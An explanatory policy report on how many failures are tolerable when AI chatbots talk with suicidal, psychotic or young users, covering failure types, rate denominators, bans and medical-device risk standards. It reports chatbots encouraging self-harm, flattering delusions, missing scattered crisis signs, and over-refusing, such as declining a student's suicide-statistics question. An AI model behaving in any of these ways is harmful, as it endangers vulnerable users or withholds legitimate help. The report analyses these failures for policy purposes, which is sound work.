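# What Failure Rates Are Tolerable in AI Chatbots Used by Vulnerable People

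## What counts as a failure, and which users are vulnerable

AI chatbots are programs that converse in everyday language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then compose each reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness. Most people use them for information, work or amusement, but some also write to them about loneliness, despair or thoughts of suicide.

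Some of a chatbot's answers will be bad. The same sentence can get different replies, even when the same person types it twice, so nobody can check every reply in advance the way an editor checks a leaflet. Developers can train the model to respond better, add software that scans for signs of danger, and display helpline numbers. These measures reduce the share of conversations that go wrong, but not to zero. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI concedes that its model may in rare cases misbehave when a user is suicidal.

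The residual failure rate is the share of relevant conversations that still go wrong after all safeguards are in place. With millions of users, even a very small rate means failures every week. How high may the rate go before the company has to change, restrict or withdraw the chatbot, and who should decide? A company that keeps its chatbot running has already accepted some rate, whether or not it has measured it. Switching the chatbot off also has consequences, because some users were getting help from it.

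### Three kinds of chatbot

Companies offer general-purpose chatbots for any task, and the best known are ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, acts as a friend, partner or fictional figure over a long period. Companies build or market therapy chatbots for mental health support. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) gives three examples: Woebot, which delivered cognitive behavioural therapy content to young adults in a randomized trial; Wysa, which combines conversation with structured exercises; and Therabot, a newer, expert-tuned system that generates its own replies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* that the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026.

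The categories overlap. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* lists a "Licensed trauma therapist" among the characters on Character.AI and a "CounselorGPT" available through ChatGPT. Many people also treat a general-purpose chatbot as a friend. This matters for any rule that depends on how a company describes its product, because the description may not reflect how people use it.

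Most emotional use of chatbots probably involves general-purpose ones. A survey of about 2,000 people by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by GMX in *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*, found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, while 5% had used a bot designed as a friend or romantic partner. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed 53 people who had used AI during a mental health crisis, and 36 of them had used ChatGPT. Because everyone in that sample had used AI, the figure indicates which chatbots such people tend to use, but not how many people in crisis use AI.

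Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for emotional support vary with the question asked. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share for emotional support at one in five among adults under 30. The share is higher among people who already use generative AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of them had sought help with coping, emotions or mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. The last figure matters most here because, if distressed people seek this kind of help more often than others do, people in danger will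 make up a larger share of a chatbot's emotional conversations than of its user base.

Companion chatbots have a smaller but fast-growing market. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022, and Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025. The best-known figure for teenagers comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which reports that 72% of US teenagers had tried one by 2025. But the definition shown to respondents, which appears in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), also included ChatGPT or Claude when used as companions. Comparable counts for therapy chatbots are hard to find. Trial enrolment is a poor substitute because, as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes, people use self-directed digital mental health tools much less in ordinary life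 than in trials.

### Who is vulnerable, and to what

A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely to be harmed by a bad response because of their age, mental state, illness or dependence on the chatbot.

Minors are the largest such group. In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that this is about 8.2 million young people. Of those users, 63% had told nobody, so in most cases no parent or clinician could have noticed a bad reply. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Among AI users aged 9 to 17, 45% of those who felt lonely at least some of the time had done so, compared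 with 31% of the rest.

Vulnerability and AI use seem to go together, but the reason is unsettled. Students who use AI when in distress also report more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to research reported in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The lead researcher cautioned that AI use might worsen distress, or distress might lead students to use AI. The roughly 5,500 students surveyed may also not resemble students elsewhere, because they came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in a programme run by the charity that surveyed them, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

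For people with suicidal thoughts, risk can change and is hard to see. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a range from a passive wish to be dead, through planning and intent, to an attempt, and stresses that a person can move in either direction within a single conversation. Past attempts and self-injury are the best predictors of later ones. A counsellor can ask about this history, but most chatbots have no access to it and no safe way to request it.

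Psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, sometimes to the point of delusion. Mania brings grandiose ideas, high energy and little need for sleep. Chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, and GAO observes that they reinforce a user's perspective rather than challenge it. Most people find this merely irritating, but it is a hazard for people with psychosis or mania. Praise for working through the night on a brilliant idea has little effect on a student with a deadline, but it may give someone entering a manic episode one more reason not to sleep.

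The same holds for groups that chatbot research has covered less. "It's fine to skip dinner if you're not hungry" is ordinary advice for most adults but dangerous for a person with anorexia. "If you missed this morning's tablet, take it now" may suit someone with a good memory, but a person with dementia may already have taken it, and may ask again in an hour.

Harm can also build up gradually. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) discusses earlier work on "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops." For example, a user voices a fear and the chatbot sympathizes with it. The user comes back surer of the fear and puts it more strongly, and the chatbot sympathizes again. Each reply might pass a safety check on its own. Zhu, Coifman and Jin conclude that a single set of safeguards will not work for everybody. Reviewers measuring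 failure rates therefore often cannot tell whether a reply was a failure without knowing who received it and what came before.

### Three kinds of failure

A harmful response is a failure in which the chatbot encourages, assists or validates something dangerous. For example, a man might write that his neighbours are sending signals through the wall, and the chatbot might reply that he is perceptive and should start logging the evidence.

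A missed risk, or false negative, is a failure to notice a danger or to act on it. For example, a woman mentions over an hour that she has stopped sleeping, has given away her dog and will soon stop being a burden to her family. She then asks for help with a thank-you letter, and the chatbot drafts it without responding to these signs. Such failures are common when the signs are scattered. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, when Common Sense Media tested leading chatbots with psychiatrists in 2025, the chatbots did better with explicit statements of crisis than with symptoms that emerged gradually.

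A false alarm, or false positive, is a crisis response to someone who is not in danger. For example, a student writing an essay might ask how many people die by suicide in the United States each year and get a helpline number instead of the figure. In 2025, RAND researchers found that Gemini would not directly answer that question. A single false alarm does less damage than a missed crisis, but abrupt refusals can themselves cause distress, and a person who has had several may stop mentioning the subject.

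Some cases fit none of these categories. A chatbot may recognize that a user is suicidal, post a helpline number and end the conversation. On a narrow reading it has acted on the danger, but Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off at such a moment may itself be a harm, and that a phone number alone falls short of what clinicians would consider adequate support. Whoever writes the scoring rules has to decide whether this counts as a failure, and a stricter rule will produce a higher failure rate from the same conversations. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI did not always agree either, reaching the same verdict in 71% to 77% of cases.

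Failures also differ in the severity of the harm they can cause, from brief distress to death. Most will not end in a death. Robert Litman, a suicide-prevention pioneer quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz, estimated that even among people whom clinicians judge to be at high risk, only three or four in a hundred die by suicide over the next couple of years. The number of failures therefore doesn't show how many people were harmed, but several families allege in lawsuits that a single run of conversations contributed to a death.

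### What to count failures against

A failure rate can change by several orders of magnitude depending on its denominator. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but that only 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. The message rate is a third of the user rate, despite using a broader definition of risk, because even a person in crisis sends many messages about other things.

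Suppose a chatbot service has 1,000,000 weekly users, and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning. An at-risk conversation is one in which the user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis or a similar danger. Counting one for each of these users gives 1,500 at-risk conversations a week. Suppose also that 15 of these go wrong in a given week, and that the average user has five conversations a week and sends ten messages in each.

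| Denominator | Weekly total | Failure rate with 15 failures |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 1,500 | 1% |
| Users | 1,000,000 | 0.0015% |
| All conversations | 5,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| All messages | 50,000,000 | 0.00003% |

All four rates are correct. A company could truthfully announce that 99.99997% of messages passed without incident in a week when one suicidal user in a hundred got a bad response. The rates below use at-risk conversations as the denominator because it is the most informative one for missed risks and for most harmful responses. It leaves out harmful replies to people who have shown no sign of danger. False alarms need a separate denominator because they happen outside at-risk conversations.

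The example service has 78,000 at-risk conversations a year. A residual failure rate of 1% means 780 failures a year, 0.1% means 78, and 0.01% means about 8.

A person's chance of encountering a failure grows with repeated use. Someone who has an at-risk conversation every week for a year has about a 41% chance of encountering at least one failure if the failure rate is 1% per conversation, and about a 5% chance if it is 0.1%. These figures assume that each conversation is independent. In practice, failures may well cluster, with the same troubled user getting bad replies repeatedly. Fewer people would then encounter a failure, but those who did would encounter more of them.

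The figure of 1,500 is probably low even for a service like ChatGPT. It leaves out people who show only implicit signs of suicidal thinking. It also leaves out people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whom OpenAI put at a further 0.07% of weekly users, with some overlap. And it comes from a general-purpose chatbot, which most people use for reasons unrelated to their mental health. A therapy chatbot attracts people because they are struggling, and a companion chatbot may attract lonely people. If 1.5% of such a service's users were at risk, ten times ChatGPT's share, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce 780 failures a year instead of 78.

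### Five views of what is tolerable

Deciding whether 780, 78 or 8 failures a year is too many requires a value judgment, and people disagree about it. Some critics hold that certain failures, such as encouraging a child to die, are unacceptable at any rate, and that a company that cannot rule them out should not offer its chatbot to the people they endanger. Those who would regulate chatbots as medical devices want the permitted rate to fall as the severity of the possible harm rises. Others think a chatbot should do at least as well as a trained crisis-line counsellor. People who weigh benefits against harms reply that many users would otherwise have no help at all, and they would accept a known rate of harm if the chatbot did enough good. The legislators behind recent chatbot laws have mostly avoided setting a failure rate above which a company or regulator must act, and think the law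 should require safety procedures and public reports instead.

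## The view that some failures are never acceptable

Some people, including several parents, reject the question of whether 780, 78 or 8 failures a year would be too many. At a US Senate hearing in September 2025, a Texas mother testified as Jane Doe about her teenage son, who had injured himself and was living in a residential treatment centre. She is suing Character.AI and alleges that its chatbot encouraged the self-harm. In her statement, included in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), she said that children have "minds and souls that cannot simply be reprogrammed once they are harmed." It makes sense to ask how many wrong charges are worth preventing because a company can refund them, but no one can reverse a death.

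Consent is also missing. Adults may accept the risks of surgery or skiing because they understand them and can refuse. A child can't do this, and a person in a suicidal crisis or a psychotic episode may be unable to when it matters. Doe testified that Character.AI had tried to hold her son to a contract, supposedly signed when he was 15, that capped its liability at $100. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), given on behalf of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, calls children "guinea pigs in a dangerous, unregulated experiment."

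The company earns money from the conversations, while the user bears the loss. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots, testified that the industry wanted "to win a race for profit" and had never aimed for safety. Senator Josh Hawley later told colleagues that no amount of profit justifies destroying families, according to Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern's journalism school.

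The irreversibility of a harm does not by itself justify a tolerable failure rate of zero, since cars and swimming pools also kill children and few people want to abolish them. Consent and profit are stronger grounds. Parents accept small risks of grave harm on a child's behalf, as with medicines, because the child stands to gain. The case for zero is therefore strongest where the child gains little. It is also stronger for harmful responses than for missed risks. Good counsellors sometimes overlook a warning sign, but no employer would keep a counsellor who urged one client in a thousand to die.

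Yet most people who hold this view attach a condition to it. Doe asked for safety testing and certification and compared them to seat belts, which prevent many deaths but not all. IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* quotes Garcia as saying that chatbot technology "in its current form" is not safe for children. If better chatbots would be acceptable, some failure rate above zero presumably would be too, though neither woman named one.

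"Never" can mean that no failure may occur, that every failure must be investigated and fixed, or that companies may not offer the service to the people at risk. Many recent rules take the last form.

### Bans and age limits

The best-known advice comes from Common Sense Media, which worked with a Stanford psychiatry lab to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion chatbots, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, said in Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025): "Until there are stronger safeguards, kids should not be using them." In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) extended the advice to Meta AI, the chatbot built into Instagram and WhatsApp. That November, Common Sense Media (2025) judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers' mental health support, although they had become better at handling explicit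 talk of suicide.

Common Sense Media rated the chatbots "unacceptable" because harm was too likely and its consequences too serious, according to CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health*. When testers posing as teenagers clearly mentioned self-harm or suicide, only about one conversation in five with Meta AI triggered an appropriate crisis response, Torney told the Senate. Even a lenient threshold would rule out a failure rate near 80%, so the group's advice doesn't show whether it would accept a chatbot that failed once in 10,000 conversations.

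Character.AI went furthest among the companies. In October 2025, facing lawsuits and political pressure, it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18, and it completed the change in late November. Adults kept open-ended chat, and teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

In 2025, three states passed laws on therapy chatbots that apply to users of any age. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals, so a company may not offer or advertise a chatbot as a therapist. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) notes that professionals may still use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but not for therapeutic decisions. Nevada bars companies from offering an AI system programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and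 from claiming that a system can provide such care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts advertising and the sale of users' health data.

The Illinois and Nevada bans apply to products that companies offer as therapy. People in those states can still confide in general-purpose chatbots, which probably account for most emotional use. The bans may prevent false claims of expertise, but they are unlikely to stop most chatbot conversations with people at risk.

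New York's new law comes closest to requiring zero failures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Minors may still use chatbots, but *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve kinds of feature that companies may not provide to them. A chatbot may not, "at any point" in an interaction, produce output that promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, or that encourages a child not to seek help from professionals or appropriate adults. The law allows no margin of error, and the maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, whether a chatbot flatters a child or promotes suicide. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), said that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which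 could complicate enforcement.

Two of the twelve prohibitions could make a chatbot more likely to miss signs that a child is at risk. One bars it from using what a child told it about their health in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The other bars it from asking about the child's emotions unprompted. Both aim to prevent dependence, but a chatbot may need to remember that a child has attempted suicide and to ask about scattered signs of danger. New York's separate law requiring crisis protocols for companion chatbots remains in force, so the attorney general may have to decide how to apply that law and the prohibitions together.

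Common Sense Media supported the bill in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The group was thus willing to back a law that lets minors use chatbots if companies remove the features it considers dangerous.

The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would bar minors from AI companions altogether. The amended text, in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), counts a chatbot as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and either shows persistent affection, takes part in conversations involving the user's emotional disclosures, or presents a lasting persona as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Depending on how courts read this definition, it could include a general-purpose chatbot that a teenager regularly confides in. Companies would have to freeze existing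 companion accounts until they had verified that the user was an adult, and typing in a birth date would not be enough.

The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot to the public while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide or injure themselves. The maximum fine would be $250,000 per offence. A chatbot's failure to detect a child's distress would not by itself be an offence.

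The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in late April 2026. The bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote in late June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). Senators have since put a different child-safety measure into the annual defence bill. That measure would help victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026). The GUARD Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

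### What "zero" means in health care

Hospitals have applied the word "never" to failures for much longer. Kenneth Kizer, then head of the US National Quality Forum, introduced the term "never event" in 2001 for medical errors so shocking that they should not happen, such as operating on the wrong leg. The forum's list also includes the suicide of a patient in a hospital's care. Hospitals in England still report several hundred never events a year. When a listed event occurs, the hospital must report it, work out how it happened and change whatever allowed it.

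The English health service has a stricter definition than the American one, listing an event only if strong safeguards exist that would have prevented it. In 2021, England's safety investigators found that several listed events did not meet this condition and recommended removing them. Encouraging a suicidal user would not meet it either, because no known safeguard can guarantee that a language model will never do this. Other chatbot failures might meet it, since software can keep an account registered to a 13-year-old out of romantic role-play, and a company can have a person review every conversation its scanner marks as an emergency.

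Zero Suicide is a programme for health systems that grew out of work at Henry Ford Health in Detroit. In 2001, Henry Ford's mental health staff set out to provide perfect depression care, which they decided had to mean no suicides. They screened patients for suicide risk, planned for their safety and followed them up closely. The suicide rate among patients fell by about three quarters in the first years. The system recorded no suicides in 2009, though some patients died by suicide in other years. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to this care.

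With a target of zero suicides, managers have to examine each death for a flaw in the system, whereas a target of cutting suicides by a tenth lets them regard the other nine tenths as expected. Critics worry that clinicians will feel blamed for deaths they could not have prevented, so the programme tells health systems to look for faults in care rather than for a culprit.

Chatbot companies could adopt the same duty, but they would find it harder to carry out. A surgical team usually learns that it operated on the wrong leg, but a chatbot company may never learn that a user died, because it sees only that the user stopped writing. If companies must investigate only the failures they know about, those that look least carefully will have the least to investigate. Companies that must answer every failure therefore also need a duty to search for failures.

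### Testing the demand for zero

If the example service reduced its residual failure rate to 1 in 100,000 at-risk conversations, it would still average about 0.8 failures a year across 78,000 such conversations. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one would be 54% in any given year and 98% over five years. The service would almost certainly violate a rule that permits no failures eventually.

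A far worse service can be just as likely to satisfy the same rule by going a year without a failure. A chatbot with 10,000 weekly users and the same share of them at risk has 780 at-risk conversations a year. If it fails in one of every 1,000, it too can expect about 0.8 failures a year, even though its failure rate is a hundred times that of the larger service.

Only withdrawing a chatbot entirely guarantees that it causes no failures. Banning minors still means tolerating some failure rate, though perhaps a much lower one, because the ban withdraws the chatbot only from the children it keeps out. If minors account for a fifth of the example service's at-risk conversations, or 15,600 a year, and 1% of these go wrong, there are 156 failures a year. Age checks that exclude 95% of the minors would leave about 780 conversations and 8 failures. The true number could be higher, because the service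 would treat the remaining children as adults and might give them none of the protections it designed for minors. Common Sense Media's testers found existing age gates easy to get around, and the GUARD Act requires only "reasonable certainty" about a user's age.

A narrower ban, on mental health support alone, would not prevent all such failures. A teenager using a chatbot for algebra may suddenly write that she wants to die. The chatbot has to reply, whatever the company's policy on therapy, and it may reply badly.

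### Where users would go instead

Opponents of bans argue that bans take away something useful. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) favours parental controls and targeted safeguards over blanket bans. ITIF, the technology-policy think tank that published it, adds that the GUARD Act would restrict speech and cut parents out of the decision. Even if chatbots did distressed users little good, a ban could fail to protect those users if they moved to something worse. A 15-year-old shut out of a well-known chatbot might borrow an adult's account, find an obscure companion app, or run a freely downloadable model with no safeguards.

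Whether this makes a ban backfire depends on how much worse the alternatives are and how many conversations move to them. If the banned chatbot fails at rate *p*, the alternatives fail at rate *q*, and a share *m* of the at-risk conversations moves, then the ban reduces failures only when *m* × *q* is less than *p*. For a chatbot that fails in 0.1% of at-risk conversations, with alternatives that fail in 2%, the ban backfires if more than 5% of conversations move. For one that fails in 80%, as Meta AI did in Common Sense Media's tests, the ban reduces failures as long as fewer than 80% move, even if the alternatives fail every time.

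Torney rejects a related argument from companies, that refusing to discuss mental health with teenagers could itself harm them. He called it "false and cynical" and said that responsible refusal protects vulnerable users, but he did not measure what teenagers do after they are refused. A better reply is that a company is responsible for its own product, just as a bar that turns away a 15-year-old is not to blame if a worse bar serves him. That may settle what the company should do, but legislators also have to care whether teenagers turn to a worse chatbot, and they can regulate every operator. Such a law would leave fewer bad alternatives than one company's withdrawal, although it would not reach a model that someone has already downloaded.

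## The medical-device view: the worse the harm, the lower the permitted rate

Medical-device regulators assume that pacemakers, insulin pumps and scanners will sometimes fail. The more harm a failure could cause, the stronger the evidence they demand and the lower the chance of failure they accept. They would tolerate nightly crashes in a sleep-tracking app but not in a ventilator. Applied to chatbots, this approach would permit some failures but require companies to justify how many.

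### How severity determines the class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that Class I devices, the least risky, generally need no review before sale, although their makers have basic duties such as registration and reporting. For Class II devices, FDA can add special controls, such as clinical data, software tests and warnings on the label. The maker of a Class III device must prove that the device itself is safe and effective, rather than showing that it resembles one already on the market.

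FDA's existing Class II category for computerized behavioural therapy covers programs that supplement ordinary care under a prescriber's supervision, so a chatbot that treats depression by itself would be a new kind of device. FDA would probably put it in Class II with special controls, or in Class III if no controls seemed sufficient. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told FDA's advisers that it would be inappropriate to test new products by comparing them with older ones and that makers should have to run randomized trials, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

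In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published four categories for medical software, from I (lowest) to IV. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and on whether the software treats or diagnoses it, guides a clinician's next step, or supplies information. Software that treats a serious condition falls in category III, or in IV if the condition is critical. The forum calls a condition critical when prompt, accurate treatment is vital to avoid death or lasting disability, and it considers patients' fragility, including that of children, a reason to choose the higher category.

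Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation normally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa. The software moves to Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health, and to Class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. EU guidance also puts software in Class III, under a separate rule, if it adapts its treatment of depression based on its own diagnostic feedback.

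| System | What determines the class | Likely class of a chatbot that treats adults with depression |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, I to III | Risk, and whether controls can manage it | II, possibly III |
| International forum, I to IV | Seriousness of the condition and role of the software | III, or IV if meant for suicidal patients |
| EU Rule 11, I to III | Worst harm that a decision based on the software may cause | IIb or III |

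Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a decision may cause, however unlikely. A strict reading would put nearly any chatbot that treats depression into Class III, since bad treatment can end in death. The class determines how much a maker must prove and who checks the proof, but not how often the chatbot may fail.

### Turning severity into a rate

If anyone works out the permitted rate, it is the manufacturer, when applying ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The European text of the standard (SIST, 2020) requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the acceptable levels. So the manufacturer proposes the limit, and a regulator or an independent assessor may challenge it.

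The standard's companion guidance splits the probability of harm into two parts:

*P* = *P1* × *P2*

*P1* is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, meaning that somebody is exposed to the danger. *P2* is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), which is identical to the international text, illustrates the split with a frayed wire inside a machine. A user is exposed to the live wire only if the insulation cracks and falls off, the user switches the machine on, and the user opens the cover. Multiplying the probabilities of these events gives a *P1* of 1 in 100,000. *P2* is 1 in 10 for an unpleasant shock, 1 in 100 for a burn and 1 in 1,000 for death, so the overall probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

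For a chatbot, the hazardous situation occurs when it gives a person in danger a harmful response or misses the danger. If *P1* is measured per at-risk conversation, it is the residual failure rate. *P2* is the chance that a failure leads to a particular harm, so it differs for a bad night, an injury and a death.

The guidance also gives an example of how a manufacturer might name ranges of probability:

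| Name | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| Probable | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Occasional | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |

A manufacturer combines these probability bands with levels of severity, from inconvenience to death, and marks the combinations it will accept. It might tolerate "occasional" brief distress but accept a death only if it is "improbable." The bands are only examples. The guidance lets manufacturers count harm per use, per device, per hour of use or within a population, so a chatbot company could make a risk of death look "improbable" by counting it per message.

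European law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. A company with a permitted failure rate of 0.1% could not stop at 0.09% if a better scanner would halve its failures with no downside for users. But it would not have to adopt a scanner that sends every sad user to a helpline, since that would remove much of the chatbot's benefit.

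### A worked example

Suppose a regulator adopts the lowest band's boundary and permits at most one death caused by a chatbot failure per million at-risk conversations. Dividing that limit by *P2* gives the highest permissible failure rate. The last column applies this rate to the example service's 78,000 at-risk conversations a year.

| Chance that a failure leads to death (*P2*) | Permitted failure rate | Failures a year |
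|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 780 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 78 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | About 8 |
| Certain | 0.0001% | 0.08 |

Every row allows the same number of deaths, about one every 13 years. The same ceiling would allow 78 deaths a year at a service a thousand times larger. A regulator who finds that intolerable needs a second limit, on total deaths, which would require large companies to achieve lower failure rates than small ones.

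A harm less severe than death can set the limit. If the regulator also allows one injury requiring medical treatment per 100,000 at-risk conversations, and one failure in 50 causes such an injury, the failure rate can be at most 0.05%. That is stricter than the 0.1% that the ceiling on deaths permits when *P2* is 1 in 1,000. The company therefore has to calculate the permitted rate for each severity and meet the lowest.

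The British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assesses industrial danger by a person's yearly risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that handle dangerous substances, classes the highest risks as unacceptable and the lowest as broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The consultancy Risktec gives the usual boundaries for a person's yearly risk of death. For members of the public, the highest tolerable risk is 1 in 10,000, and a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Workers, who are paid for the job and trained in its dangers, may face up to 1 in 1,000.

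Unlike a ceiling per conversation, these figures apply to a person's total risk over a year, which grows with repeated use. Someone might have 52 at-risk conversations a year with a chatbot that fails in 0.1% of them. If *P2* is 1 in 1,000, that person's added risk of death is about 1 in 19,000 a year. This is inside the tolerable region, so the company would still have to make every reasonably practicable improvement. If *P2* is 1 in 100, the added risk is about 1 in 1,900 a year, which is five times the limit for the public.

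An average across all users can hide this. With a *P2* of 1 in 100, the same service would cause about 0.8 deaths a year among its million users, so the average user's risk would be below 1 in 1,000,000 and count as broadly acceptable. But nearly all of that risk would fall on the small group who write to the chatbot in a crisis. The yearly limits make sense for chatbots only if the company applies them to the risk faced by the most exposed users.

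HSE's limits are also easy to misuse, even in the industries they were made for. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets*, call such targets "misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied." Applying them to chatbots is harder still, because no one can yet calculate the chance that a bad reply will kill someone, as engineers often can for a person near a leak or an explosion.

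### The number nobody has measured

The permitted rate changes a hundredfold depending on whether *P2* is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and nobody knows which is closer. To measure *P2*, researchers would have to find many failures, follow the people who received them and work out which later harms the failures caused. *P2* can't be calculated from known deaths alone, because no one knows how many similar failures ended without a death. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) told FDA that evaluators lack adequate methods for judging how mental health chatbots perform in the real world. Evaluators often rely on outcomes that are hard to measure, such as patients' own reports of depression or suicidal thoughts.

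Robert Litman's estimate that three or four in a hundred high-risk people die by suicide within a couple of years implies a rough weekly risk of 1 in 3,000, if the deaths are spread evenly over two years. When a chatbot misses a risk, the main loss is a chance to prevent a death that would otherwise happen. If that chance lasts about a week, *P2* for missed risks should average no more than about 1 in 3,000 for such people. The ceiling of one death per million conversations would then permit a failure rate of at least 0.3%.

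This calculation is crude, because suicide risk comes in peaks and people may turn to a chatbot at those moments. Being ignored may also deepen someone's despair. But the calculation shows why harmful responses need a stricter limit than missed risks. A chatbot that encourages suicide can help cause a death that would not otherwise have occurred, so the user's existing risk doesn't cap *P2*.

One of the ISO guidance's two suggestions for cases like this is to set the unknown probability to 1, as in the last row of the table. The example service would then be allowed one failure in about 13 years, a rate far too low for its owner to demonstrate by testing. The guidance recommends this method mainly where the result is clearly negligible or clearly too high. Applied to chatbots, it would rule out every product, including one that did very little harm.

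When the probability of harm cannot be estimated at all, the other suggestion is to judge the risk by its severity alone and focus on preventing the hazardous situation entirely. Applied literally to suicide, this means the device view again permits no failures.

A range is more useful. The guidance says that when an estimate is doubtful, manufacturers often have to give a broad range or show that the probability is no worse than some value. A company could publish its measured failure rate, state the range of *P2* it considers plausible and explain what follows at each end. If its chatbot were acceptable only at the optimistic end, a regulator could require supervision by clinicians or limit who may use it until there was better evidence. *P2* would remain uncertain, but outsiders could see the company's assumption and challenge it.

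### What FDA's advisers wanted

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health on November 6, 2025. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that FDA gave the committee. A patient with major depressive disorder is sometimes tearful under mounting stress and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The doctor can prescribe a chatbot that imitates a conversation with a therapist, which the patient would use alone at home. Its label limits it to adults aged 22 or over who are not already in therapy.

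The committee thought such a chatbot could bring treatment to people sooner, especially in places with few therapists, but it worried about missed or misread signs of danger, invented advice, changes in the underlying model and overuse. It wanted a doctor to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. Members also discussed a button to connect the patient to further help with a single tap.

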